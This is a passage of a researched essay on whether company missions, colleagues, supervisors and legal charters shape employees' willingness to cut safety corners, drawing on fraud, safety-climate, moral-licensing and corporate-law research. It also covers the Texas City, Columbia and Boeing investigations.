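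Advisers who joined colleagues with an above-average rate of fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the next three years. If 18 in every 1,000 advisers would otherwise have committed fraud, about 25 would do so after joining such colleagues. The researchers also assigned advisers to branches at random on paper 5,000 times, and none of these assignments produced an effect as large as the actual one.

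The new colleagues' influence did not come through their supervisors. A supervisor with a record of fraud made no detectable difference, and leaving supervisors out of the analysis did not change the result. The effect appeared somewhat stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, as expected if advisers learned from the people they talked to most. Two of the researchers later wrote in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that co-workers seem to learn bad behavior from one another more easily than good.

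An adviser's own past predicted fraud much better than their colleagues did. About 15% of advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger also committed it in the three years after, compared with 1.65% of the others. An employer that wants honest advisers would therefore gain more from vetting new hires than from moving advisers between branches. The data also don't show what advisers learned from their new colleagues. They may have come to think that cheating was normal, which lowers *s*, or noticed that cheats rarely got caught, which lowers *p*.

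### A written rule against a team's habits

If colleagues matter this much, a code of conduct may be useless in a team that ignores it. *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions* (Koetz and Hudson, 2025) tested this with 374 American managers recruited online. Each read about Alex, a new manager choosing a supplier, who receives an expensive phone from one of the bidders. The researchers randomly varied three facts. The company's code either told staff to return all gifts or did not mention gifts. The punishment for breaking the rules was either possible dismissal and prosecution or a verbal warning and some training. Over 90 days, Alex had seen the other managers either return every gift or keep every gift. Participants rated how likely Alex was to keep the phone, from 1 to 7.

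| Code | Punishment | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention gifts | Weak | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Does not mention gifts | Strong | 1.75 | 5.59 |
| Tells staff to return gifts | Weak | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Tells staff to return gifts | Strong | 1.93 | 4.27 |

Colleagues' behavior changed the rating by between 2.3 and 3.8 points. The best combination of rule and punishment lowered the rating by 0.9 points when colleagues kept gifts and made almost no difference when colleagues returned them. A clear rule without serious punishment had very little effect.

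Koetz and Hudson also concluded that strong punishment backfires when the code doesn't cover the issue and colleagues misbehave. The evidence is thin, since the rise from 5.18 to 5.59 could be due to chance. They argue that a harsh policy nobody applies convinces staff that all the company's rules are for show.

The experiment probably exaggerates the influence of colleagues, because in real workplaces some people keep the gift and others return it. Its participants also predicted what a fictional manager would do, which is even further from behavior than stating their own intentions. But the experiment suggests one way colleagues exert influence, because participants who read that everybody kept gifts thought the company less likely to punish anyone, whatever its policy said. In the shortcut rule, an engineer who watches teammates mark failed tests as passed will lower their estimate of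 *p* as well as of *s*.

People seem to underrate how much their colleagues influence them. In an earlier round, the researchers asked participants to explain what Alex would do and what they would do in Alex's place. The 34 who read about a clear rule, strong punishment and colleagues who kept gifts cited colleagues 22 times as a reason for Alex to accept, but only three times as a reason to accept themselves. They may have been unwilling to admit that they would copy others. But if they sincerely believed they would not, an engineer could also sincerely promise to report failures and still follow the team.

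### What supervisors do when work falls behind

A manager can influence a whole team at once, and many safety researchers consider supervisors more important than any document. Their central concept is safety climate, employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with speed or output. The psychologist Dov Zohar, who developed the concept, measures it by asking workers what their bosses do. In *Measurement and Improvement of Safety Climate*, Zohar (2024) quotes questions about whether a supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule" and whether senior management corrects hazards "even if it's costly". Researchers then average the answers within a team or company.

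The questions concern conflicts because a manager who praises safety on a quiet day gives up nothing. At a company whose stated value is "safety before speed," every engineer has read the same words, but one may have a supervisor who postpones the launch without complaint, while another's supervisor asks whether the rerun is really necessary. After this happens a few times, the two engineers will have different ideas of what the company wants.

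Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that safety climate varied between work groups in the same company, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion. A company's overall climate was related to how safely people worked, but only through the climate in their own group. If that is right, a board's commitment to safety affects an engineer only to the extent that the engineer's supervisor acts on it. Chief executives also seem to affect workers' injuries only indirectly, according to a study described in ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries*.

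Two meta-analyses have pooled the research. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues combined studies of personal and workplace influences. Workers' knowledge of safety and their motivation to be safe had the strongest links with safe behavior, closely followed by climate. But the climate of the work group had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. The link between motivation and safe behavior leaves some room for a mission, which might raise motivation directly.

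Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, paid more attention to timing. Many earlier studies had compared current safety climate with past injuries, which cannot show that climate prevents injuries. Across 11 samples of groups or organizations where researchers measured climate first, better climate was associated with fewer later injuries, with a correlation of −0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Of the factors surveyed, perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor.

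In the ten samples where injuries came first, the correlation with later climate was −0.29. Employees who see a colleague get hurt apparently conclude that management does not care much about safety. Influence probably runs both ways. Beus and colleagues say that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the margins of error around the two figures overlap almost completely. The link between climate and injuries also varied so much between studies that climate may make no difference in some workplaces, and it weakened as researchers tracked injuries for longer.

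The injury records may also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit that found up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses in the United States may go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the worst workplaces look safer than they are, and the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than −0.24. Only two of the samples were limited to the more serious injuries that American law requires employers to record. They found almost no link, but they covered only 50 groups, too few to settle the matter.

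### Coaching supervisors

A few experiments have tested whether climate changes behavior by trying to change what supervisors do. In Zohar (2002), *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their recent dealings with their line supervisor. Each supervisor received weekly feedback on how often those dealings had concerned safety, showing how safety ranked against speed and schedules. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a priority. Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more often. In their groups, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while the comparison groups changed little.

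Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, studied what supervisors say to workers. The study covered 364 workers in 14 paired work groups at a heavy manufacturing plant, according to slides by Zohar (2014). For each supervisor, seven to nine workers described their latest conversation. A supervisor might have told someone to take a break if they were tired, or that a job had to be finished on time. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, supervisors had two private feedback sessions on how far they had combined safety with production in these conversations. The other supervisors received no feedback.

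The researchers compared questionnaires from eight weeks before and eight weeks after the 12-week program. Safety climate, teamwork and safety behavior improved in the groups whose supervisors received feedback. Their scores in safety audits, which did not depend on the workers' answers, also improved. The comparison groups did not change, except that their workers also reported safer behavior. Some of the reported improvement may therefore have happened without the feedback, so the audits are the better evidence.

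The intervention took only two conversations with each supervisor, and the company's mission stayed the same throughout, which supports the view that managers matter more than written statements. But the evidence comes from a few factories, and much of it from Zohar and colleagues. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found ten studies that tried to change safety climate or norms, and counted only Zohar's as a randomized trial. It found none that tried to change an organization's safety culture as a whole. The workers in these studies were also mainly protecting themselves. A faulty product endangers strangers, and an engineer may need a stronger reason to speak up about one than a worker needs to put in earplugs.

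### Texas City, Columbia and Boeing

Three investigations of large organizations compared what managers said about safety with what staff thought mattered. The first examined BP, an oil company whose stated goals were no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. On March 23, 2005, workers at its Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured about 180. Crews there commonly filled the tower above the level in the written procedure because they worried that too little liquid would damage the equipment.

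A few months earlier, consultants had surveyed workers at the site. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, the survey found that managers recognized and rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had reduced personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, and had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The same caution applies to the meta-analyses, since a climate that prevents falls may not prevent a disaster.

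The Baker panel found large differences among BP's refineries, although all had the same corporate goals. At Cherry Point in Washington State, relations between managers and workers were open and trusting. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established that kind of trust. The stated goals cannot explain these differences, but local managers and colleagues might.

NASA put up posters urging staff to speak up if something was not safe. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and reminding readers of the posters. He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven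 astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. Foam had come loose on most earlier flights for which photographs existed, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. NASA was also trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. Rocha knew the mission, saw that it applied and wrote the objection, so the failure came at the last step, when he did not send it.

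The Boeing investigation examined a company's everyday work rather than a single accident. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration to convene a panel of experts to review the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported that it had found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched the company's descriptions. Senior managers and other employees saw the safety culture differently. Many employees could not explain the company's safety efforts, and some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

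These cases fit the theory well, but investigators chose them because something had gone wrong. Suppose staff at 600 of 1,000 large industrial sites think output counts for more than safety, and this belief has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find the belief at about 60% of the sites that had a disaster, and would be tempted to blame it. They also know the outcome, which makes an ignored warning look more obvious than it did at the time.

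The second problem doesn't apply to some of the evidence, because the consultants surveyed Texas City before the explosion and Rocha wrote the email while the crew was still alive. The comparison of BP's refineries also helps with the first problem, since it included sites without a comparable disaster. But the comparison weakens any claim that a bad climate reliably leads to catastrophe, because Toledo and Whiting had similar problems and did not explode.

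The cases also cannot separate the influence of managers from that of financial incentives. At Texas City, what managers rewarded was both a signal from leadership and an incentive. Sheedy's experiment is better evidence on this point because it varied the two separately.

### How a mission could work through other people

The mission could still be useful by changing how people expect one another to behave. Suppose that in a team of ten engineers, two would report a failed test whatever the others did, two would never report one, and six would report only if they expected most of the team to do so. If the six expect silence, only two people report, and if they expect reports, eight do, so either expectation proves correct.

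The team can settle into either habit, and a mission could move it from one to the other without making anybody care more about safety. To do that, it would have to convince each of the six that the others took it seriously too. Reading it alone on a website is unlikely to convince them, but discussing it together with a manager present might. Khan's group sessions did no better than private ones, but those health workers did not work in a team. The example also suggests why the same text could succeed at one site and fail at another, as BP's goals seem to have done.

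A manager's decision is more persuasive than a written statement because the manager gives something up to make it. The job applicant in the earlier example learned almost nothing from seeing the word "integrity" on a company's website. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that managers care about safety. Managers who care would delay a launch over a failed test 60% of the time, and managers who don't would delay it 5% of the time. One delayed launch should raise the engineer's estimate that the managers care to about 92%. If they launch despite the failed test, the estimate should fall to about 30%.

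That fits Guiso and colleagues' finding that company performance correlated with the integrity employees saw in their managers, but not with the integrity companies advertised. But a serious conflict between safety and a launch may come up only once in several years. Most engineers will not have witnessed the last one, so they will judge their managers partly by what colleagues say happened.

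## The case that a mission can make risk-taking worse

Some researchers worry more about missions that employees believe in than about missions nobody takes seriously, which do little harm. A mission that employees believe in makes *m* negative in the rule for the shortcut if they come to see the shortcut as deserved, loyal or urgent.

### Credit for good works

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested moral licensing, the feeling that good deeds have earned a person some leeway. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. Workers got 10% of their pay in advance and were also paid for any image they marked as illegible, according to Quartz. A dishonest worker could keep the advance without doing the work, or mark readable images as illegible.

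Workers who read that their employer would donate a sum equal to a percentage of their wages to UNICEF's education programs were more likely to cheat than other workers. In the version published in 2021, with over 1,500 workers, the increase was 24%, up from 20% in the 2017 draft. If 20 of every 100 workers would have cheated anyway, about 25 would after reading about the donation.

The wording of the message mattered. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that the number of workers who cheated rose by 30% when the employer said the donation was made "on behalf of the workers". In the draft of *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) report that the same donation had no statistically significant effect without that phrase. This fits the theory, because the phrase gives workers a share of the credit. But the dependence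 on that phrase also makes the result harder to apply to companies that describe their good works in the usual way, without crediting workers.

Resentment could explain some of the cheating. In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut some workers' wages and gave the money to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when they redirected 29%. Those workers may have felt entitled to cheat or wanted to get even for lower pay. Chicago Booth also describes an experiment by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier, who asked about 3,000 temporary workers for advertising slogans. When the employer donated to Doctors Without Borders, 52% completed an optional second set, compared with 61% when there was no donation. Cassar and Meier argue that charity works badly when workers suspect the employer of using it as a tool.

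### Later tests of licensing

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found the opposite of List and Momeni's result. They hired 3,907 people on the same marketplace to enter information into the contact forms on five interior designers' websites. Workers could also earn a bonus of 10 cents for each voicemail they left with a designer and 25 cents for each designer who answered a survey by phone. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, and nobody answered the calls, so they knew that every claim of a completed survey was false.

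Some workers first read that the company strove to be honest, ethical and fair. Others read that it gave 5% of its profits to help the community and the environment. Half of the workers in each group also read that the company would check a random 5% of jobs.

| What workers read | Skipped at least one website | Claimed at least one false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethical values | 20.4% | 7.6% |
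| Donations | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Warning of checks | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Ethical values and warning | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Donations and warning | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Misconduct was lower with every message, but the evidence for the value statements is weaker than the table suggests. Neither statement alone produced a drop clearly larger than chance would explain until the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. After the adjustment, the statements reduced skipping by 3 to 5 percentage points and false claims by about 3. One of the adjustments was for how long each worker took to finish the job, which is questionable because skipping work shortens that time.

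Among the third of workers whose characteristics made them most likely to cheat, each statement reduced the share who made false claims by about 8 percentage points. The statements made no difference among the other workers. This counts against Ladd's argument that people who need a code will not follow it.

The value statements added little once workers expected checks. Burbano and Chiles suggest that checks made workers feel distrusted, since 72.3% of warned workers thought the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78.1% of unwarned workers. But the groups that got both messages behaved about as well as those that got only the warning, or slightly better. These results therefore give a company that already audits its test logs no reason to stop.

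One of their results resembles licensing. Workers who reported volunteering and donating more than average were 3 points more likely to skip work and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. The researchers wondered whether workers who cheated had exaggerated their good deeds to feel better, so they asked again four months later under another company's name. About half of the workers replied, and the link was still there. But a person who lies about phone calls may also lie about volunteering in both surveys.

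Research on licensing outside work is also mixed. In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A year earlier, Blanken and colleagues had tried three times to reproduce well-known experiments in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then behaved less generously, and failed each time. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed the 91 studies, allowing for journals' preference for positive results. The estimate fell to 0.18 by one method and to about zero by another.

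Licensing is therefore possible but uncertain, and a mission is probably most likely to cause it when it gives employees personal credit for the organization's good works. Even then it does not always happen, since Khan's health workers visited more households after a senior official praised them. Pressure from managers may also contribute. Sam Yam and colleagues found that people who helped at work because their employer pushed them to felt more entitled afterward, while those who helped voluntarily did not. A compulsory volunteering day involves that kind of pressure more than a mission statement does.

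All of this work measures cheating at the employer's expense, such as taking pay for work not done, and not cheating the employer might welcome, such as an engineer marking a failed test as passed so that the product can launch on time.

### Cheating for the company

Researchers call wrongdoing meant to benefit the organization unethical pro-organizational behavior. In 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell developed the standard measure, a short questionnaire in which employees rate how far they agree that, to help their organization, they would, for example, exaggerate the quality of its products or keep bad news about them from customers. The engineer who hides a failed test to protect the company's reputation would be keeping bad news from customers.

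The researchers expected employees who identified strongly with their organization, meaning they felt its successes and failures as their own, to be more willing to do things like lie to a customer for its benefit. In two surveys, this was true mainly of employees who also believed strongly in returning favors. Such employees may see the lie as a way to repay a good employer, or may expect a reward for it later.

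Harun and Taib, in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, cite work in which employees who identified strongly with their organization were more likely to see unethical pro-organizational acts as ethical if their department looked after its own interests. They also cite studies that link the behavior to job insecurity and pressure to perform. An engineer who loves the company, fears for its survival and works in a team that mainly serves its own interests would meet most of these conditions.

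Burbano and Chiles argue that a value statement reduces misconduct because workers who share the employer's values support its goals and stop cheating it. Akerlof and Kranton's insider works hard for the same reason. But an employee who adopts the company's goals also has more reason to cheat outsiders on its behalf. A mission could therefore reduce padded expense claims while increasing the number of failed tests that staff hide from customers. A manager who looked only at the expense claims would think the mission had made staff more honest. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that measures both kinds of cheating.

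Leaders appear to influence this behavior as well. Harun and Taib (2026) pooled 12 studies with 6,892 participants, nearly all in Asia or the United States. Employees whose leaders behaved unethically were more willing to do wrong for the organization. The correlation was about 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in that willingness. Unethical leaders included those who broke rules for the company's benefit and those who were abusive or authoritarian.

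Most of the studies were surveys, so they cannot show that the leaders caused the behavior. Only 862 of the participants took part in experiments, and they read about an imaginary boss. About a third of the participants came from an earlier meta-analysis, which Harun and Taib counted as one of their 12 studies. Results also varied widely between studies, and one statistical test suggested that researchers had left weak results unpublished. The finding is consistent with the evidence on safety climate, but it is weak evidence about missions because it does not compare employees who had a mission with employees who did not.

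The questionnaire has its own weakness, because it records what people say they would do. Many will not admit that they would deceive a customer. Others may agree with the statement out of loyalty but hesitate when a real customer could get hurt.

### Urgent words and careful words

A mission might also affect behavior through the pace it suggests. *The Motivation of Mission Statements* (Kanze, Conley and Higgins, 2021) builds on a psychological theory that distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. In a state of locomotion, people want to get moving and keep moving. In a state of assessment, they want to compare the options and choose correctly. Kanze and colleagues expected people in a state of locomotion to treat ethical rules as obstacles.

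The researchers tested this on American franchises, which are chains of restaurants, shops and services with independently owned branches. They compared 148 franchises that had settled lawsuits brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, over ten years with 411 from a magazine's list of leading franchises that had no such settlements. A computer program counted the urgent and careful words in each mission statement, using lists of 34 words of each kind approved by experts on the theory. The urgent words included "speed", "dare" and "momentum", and the careful ones included "assess", "review" and "consider", according to HRM Online's *Mission statements are more valuable than you might think*.

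Urgent words made up 2.12% of the words in the mission statements of franchises that had faced lawsuits and 1.27% in those of other franchises. Careful words made up 0.39% and 1.21%, respectively. The average statement had 117 words, so the sued franchises' statements had, on average, about one more urgent word and one fewer careful word.

Such a small difference in wording is unlikely to cause lawsuits by itself, and it may be a sign of a hurried company. Big chains also employ more people and so attract more suits, but the link remained after Kanze and colleagues adjusted for the number of employees and locations, the franchise's age and its industry. It also held when they looked only at franchises on the magazine's list, although just 32 of those had faced suits.

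In their checks, ordinary action verbs were no more common in the mission statements of franchises that had faced lawsuits, so the problem lay with words about speed and momentum. Moral language made no detectable difference either, so a company cannot count on the word "ethical" to offset a mission that emphasizes speed.

The experiments are better evidence that wording can affect decisions. Kanze and colleagues asked participants to act as franchise managers and randomly gave each one a mission statement with either urgent or careful wording. Participants then decided what to do in situations based on real discrimination cases, such as whether to fire an employee with a disability. HRM Online reports that those with the urgent statement were four times as likely to make a decision that broke the rules. Most participants already knew the rules, but those with the urgent statement seem to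 have thought about them less because they wanted to finish quickly.

The experiment compared an urgent mission statement with a careful one, so we can't tell whether the urgent one made people behave worse or the careful one made them behave better. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants had just read the statement, while the engineer may not have looked at the company's for years. Discrimination is also different from a safety shortcut, although both can involve breaking a known rule to save time.

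Fortune (2019) discussed the research alongside the example of Uber, the ride-hailing company, which dropped "always be hustlin'" from its values and added "do the right thing" under a new chief executive. Uber was changing much else at the time, so we cannot tell what effect the new wording had. The franchise study suggests that removing urgent language may be unnecessary. Some franchises without violations used urgent and careful words equally, which led the researchers to argue that careful wording can offset urgent wording.

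The evidence that time pressure changes behavior is stronger than the evidence that words about speed do. In a 1973 experiment that Kanze and colleagues cite, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee priests and ministers to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Half of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, the biblical story of a man who helps a stranger. They helped somewhat more often than the others, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Having a mission in mind may have made students slightly more likely to help, but being late reduced helping far more.

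### The argument for haste

Besides creating psychological pressure, a mission can supply an argument for taking the shortcut. Suppose the engineer's product is a heart monitor that will save lives. An engineer who believes in the mission might reason that people die every day the monitor is unavailable, and that if the company doesn't launch soon, a careless rival will take the market with a more dangerous monitor. Stopping to rerun the test could lose the company its lead, so the engineer might conclude that anyone who cares about patients should let the test pass.

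Each step could be true, and some AI companies use a version of this argument to explain why they build systems they consider dangerous. Whether it justifies a particular shortcut depends on numbers that the argument doesn't include.

Because delay can lead to deaths, a mission to save lives sometimes justifies haste, but not always. If the monitor would save 100 lives a year, a one-night delay would lead to about 0.3 more deaths on average. Suppose that skipping the rerun raises the chance of a serious defect from 1% to 3%, and that such a defect would kill 50 people before a recall. Skipping it would then cause one more death on average, so the rerun is worth a night's delay. It would not be worth a month's delay, which would lead to about eight more deaths.

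The claim about the rival needs the same treatment. Let *q* be the chance that waiting hands the market to the rival, and suppose the rival's monitor has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Waiting then carries a risk of

(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 10%,

and launching without the rerun carries a risk of 3%. The shortcut is safer only if *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%. One night is unlikely to make that much difference. If it raises the chance of losing the market by one percentage point, waiting has a risk of 1.09%, which is far below 3%. Even this calculation favors haste, because it assumes that the rival will stay out of the market if the company launches first. If the rival launches anyway, patients face both monitors.

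An engineer can also reuse the argument that "someone worse will do it" at the next failed test. If each shortcut adds two percentage points to the risk, five of them raise the risk of the company's monitor from 1% to 11%, making it riskier than the careless rival's product. The rival's engineers may be reasoning the same way. Two companies that each think the other reckless can both drop their checks, which makes each one's opinion of the other more justified.

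Some evidence suggests that rivalry has this effect on loyal staff. Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon reported in 2016 that employees who identified with their organization were more willing to do wrong for it, partly because they justified the act to themselves. The link was stronger among employees who thought their industry was fiercely competitive. Employees who believed their competitors were dangerous as well as strong would have a ready excuse for wrongdoing.

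### When the same mission is a reason to stop

The engineer could start from the same mission and reach the opposite conclusion. If the aim is to save patients, a death caused by the company's monitor matters as much as one caused by the rival's. A scandal could also put doctors off all heart monitors, including safe ones. And if the company's product has become the more dangerous of the two, the mission is a reason to let the rival launch first.

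A mission's wording affects how easily employees can justify stopping a project. A company whose mission is "to be the first to put a heart monitor in every home" cannot fulfill it by stopping, but one whose mission is "that heart patients live longer" can, because that mission doesn't specify who must help them. Adding a condition is more restrictive than either wording. If the mission also says that the company will release no monitor with an unexplained test failure, an engineer can no longer weigh the failure against the lives that a quick launch might save.

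But wording alone probably will not be enough, since an engineer determined to launch can decide that a failure is "explained" by a faulty sensor. It also matters who estimates the risks. The people who most want to launch are poorly placed to judge how careless the rival is or how much a night's delay would matter. Belief in a mission could bias an engineer's estimates much as volume pay biased the loan officers' ratings, even without a bonus.

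The company could instead give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the launch, and require whoever wants to skip the test to show that skipping it is safe. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's managers did the reverse and asked engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineer could still argue for haste, but would have to estimate the harm from delay and the threat from the rival, and defend those numbers to the person deciding.

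## What a legal charter binds, and whom

A company could let someone who gains nothing from a launch decide whether the product is safe, and write that arrangement into its legal charter, where managers in a hurry cannot easily change it. A charter can also commit the company to a purpose other than profit. Suppose the charter of the engineer's company commits it to helping heart patients live longer. That clause is legally binding, but it has almost no direct legal effect on the engineer.

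### Who owes the duty

The directors of an American corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Senior officers, such as the chief executive, owe similar duties. A purpose clause changes what directors and officers must or may aim for. But an engineer's obligations come from the employment contract, the company's rules and general law, and they are the same whether the company exists for stockholders or for patients.

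An organization's legal form determines how tightly its purpose binds its directors. A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not pay out its surplus to the people who control it, so the money has to go toward the purpose. The state's attorney general can take directors to court for abandoning that purpose. Courts rarely let donors, or the people a charity exists to help, bring such a case.

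A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' interests. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors must also weigh the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, neither the statute nor the courts have explained how much weight each interest should get, so directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth.

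The legal standard is easy to meet. A decision satisfies it if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the board hears about the failed test, takes advice and launches anyway because a delay would cost $50 million. A court would probably accept either that decision or a decision to delay, so the law does more to protect caution than to require it.

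Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors who lose usually pay no damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so stockholders have little reason to sue.

| Person | Nonprofit | Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Must pursue the purpose | Must balance profit, the people affected and the stated benefit |
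| Attorney general | Can enforce the purpose in court | Has no special role in enforcing the balance |
| Stockholder | Does not exist | Can sue with a large enough holding |
| Patient | Usually cannot sue | Cannot sue to enforce the stated benefit |
| Engineer | Gets no new duty or right | Gets no new duty or right, but can sue as a stockholder with enough shares |

If a manager orders the engineer to mark the test as passed, the purpose clause gives the engineer no right to refuse. An engineer fired for refusing would have to rely on whistleblower and safety laws, which would also apply at an ordinary company.

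Another part of Delaware law bears more directly on product testing, and it applies with or without a special purpose. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after its ice cream caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. Stockholders of the engineer's company could sue under the same rule if its board had no means of hearing about failed tests.

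Ordinary companies also leave managers some room to be careful. Fried and Reiter note that managers can get away with sacrificing profit if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional, and one night's delay is all three. A public benefit corporation can make large, open and lasting sacrifices, such as canceling the monitor or refusing to sell the company. By contrast, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because the offer was so high.

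### From the boardroom to the test bench

A charter can still affect the engineer through the people it does bind. Directors choose the chief executive, who appoints the managers who decide on releases. Directors who own no shares may prefer a chief executive who asks about failed tests. But if safety climate depends on each supervisor, as Zohar and Luria's results suggest, an impatient supervisor four levels down could undo a careful board's work.

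A charter can affect risk decisions more directly through spending. If the company buys a second test bench, the engineer can rerun the test that afternoon and doesn't have to choose between sleeping and making sure the launch is safe. Directors who are allowed to accept lower profits can approve the purchase more easily, and the bench helps even if nobody on the engineer's team cares about the mission.

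A charter might also attract careful engineers if it is a better guide to the employer than a mission statement. A company can become a public benefit corporation with little more than a charter amendment and a stockholder vote, so applicants learn only a little more from that status than from a value on a website. Becoming a nonprofit costs founders much more because they give up any claim to the profits. Nonprofits also can't offer company shares as pay, which should discourage applicants who mainly want to get rich.

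Finally, the engineer can cite the clause to the release manager. Pointing out that the law requires directors to consider patients may make the objection sound less personal, and the manager can repeat the argument to an angry sales team. But a colleague who wants to launch can cite the same clause, because the monitor also helps patients.

### When the owners change

In 1997 the economist Benjamin Esty studied how legal form affects risk at American savings institutions, which take deposits and mostly lend money for homes. Some were mutuals, which formally belong to their depositors and have no stockholders. Others had stockholders who could collect the profits. During the 1980s the stock institutions had more variable profits than the mutuals and put more money into risky assets. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership took more risk afterward.

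Suppose a stockholder-owned institution has $100 million in assets and owes $97 million to depositors, whose savings the government insures. A property venture has an even chance of making $10 million or losing $12 million, so it loses $1 million on average. If it succeeds, the stockholders gain $10 million. If it fails, they lose only their own $3 million, and the government covers the other $9 million. On average they gain $3.5 million. A mutual has no stockholders to collect the $10 million, and its salaried managers could lose their jobs if the venture failed.

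Esty's evidence has the usual weakness that institutions choose whether to convert, and some may have converted because they already planned to expand into riskier business. Conversion also raises new money, which managers have to invest. But the comparison at least follows the same institutions before and after the change.

Research on hospitals is more mixed. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled 15 studies covering more than 26,000 American hospitals and 38 million patients. Adults in private for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death than those in private nonprofits, so if 50 of every 1,000 patients died in nonprofits, 51 would die in for-profits. The studies were observational, and a difference that small could come from for-profits having sicker patients. In 2014 Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that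 did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and the researchers found no difference in death rates.

Legal form seems to have had a larger effect on records. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, pays hospitals more for patients with more severe diagnoses. Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner examined how hospitals classified patients with pneumonia and similar infections between 1989 and 1996. The share in the highest-paying category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. Some of the new classifications may have been accurate, but the pattern resembles the engineer's temptation to log a convenient result.

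Nonprofit status does not make an organization indifferent to money either. Mark Duggan (2000) studied a California program that paid hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals responded to the payments as strongly as for-profit hospitals. Only government hospitals, which could not keep the extra money, responded differently.

Together, these studies suggest that legal form affects conduct mainly by determining who profits from a risk, and that the purpose matters less. Fried and Reiter's account of the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, fits this conclusion. A charitable trust controls the company and uses its income to run a school. The trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals above profit, so a charitable owner can want profit as much as an investor does.

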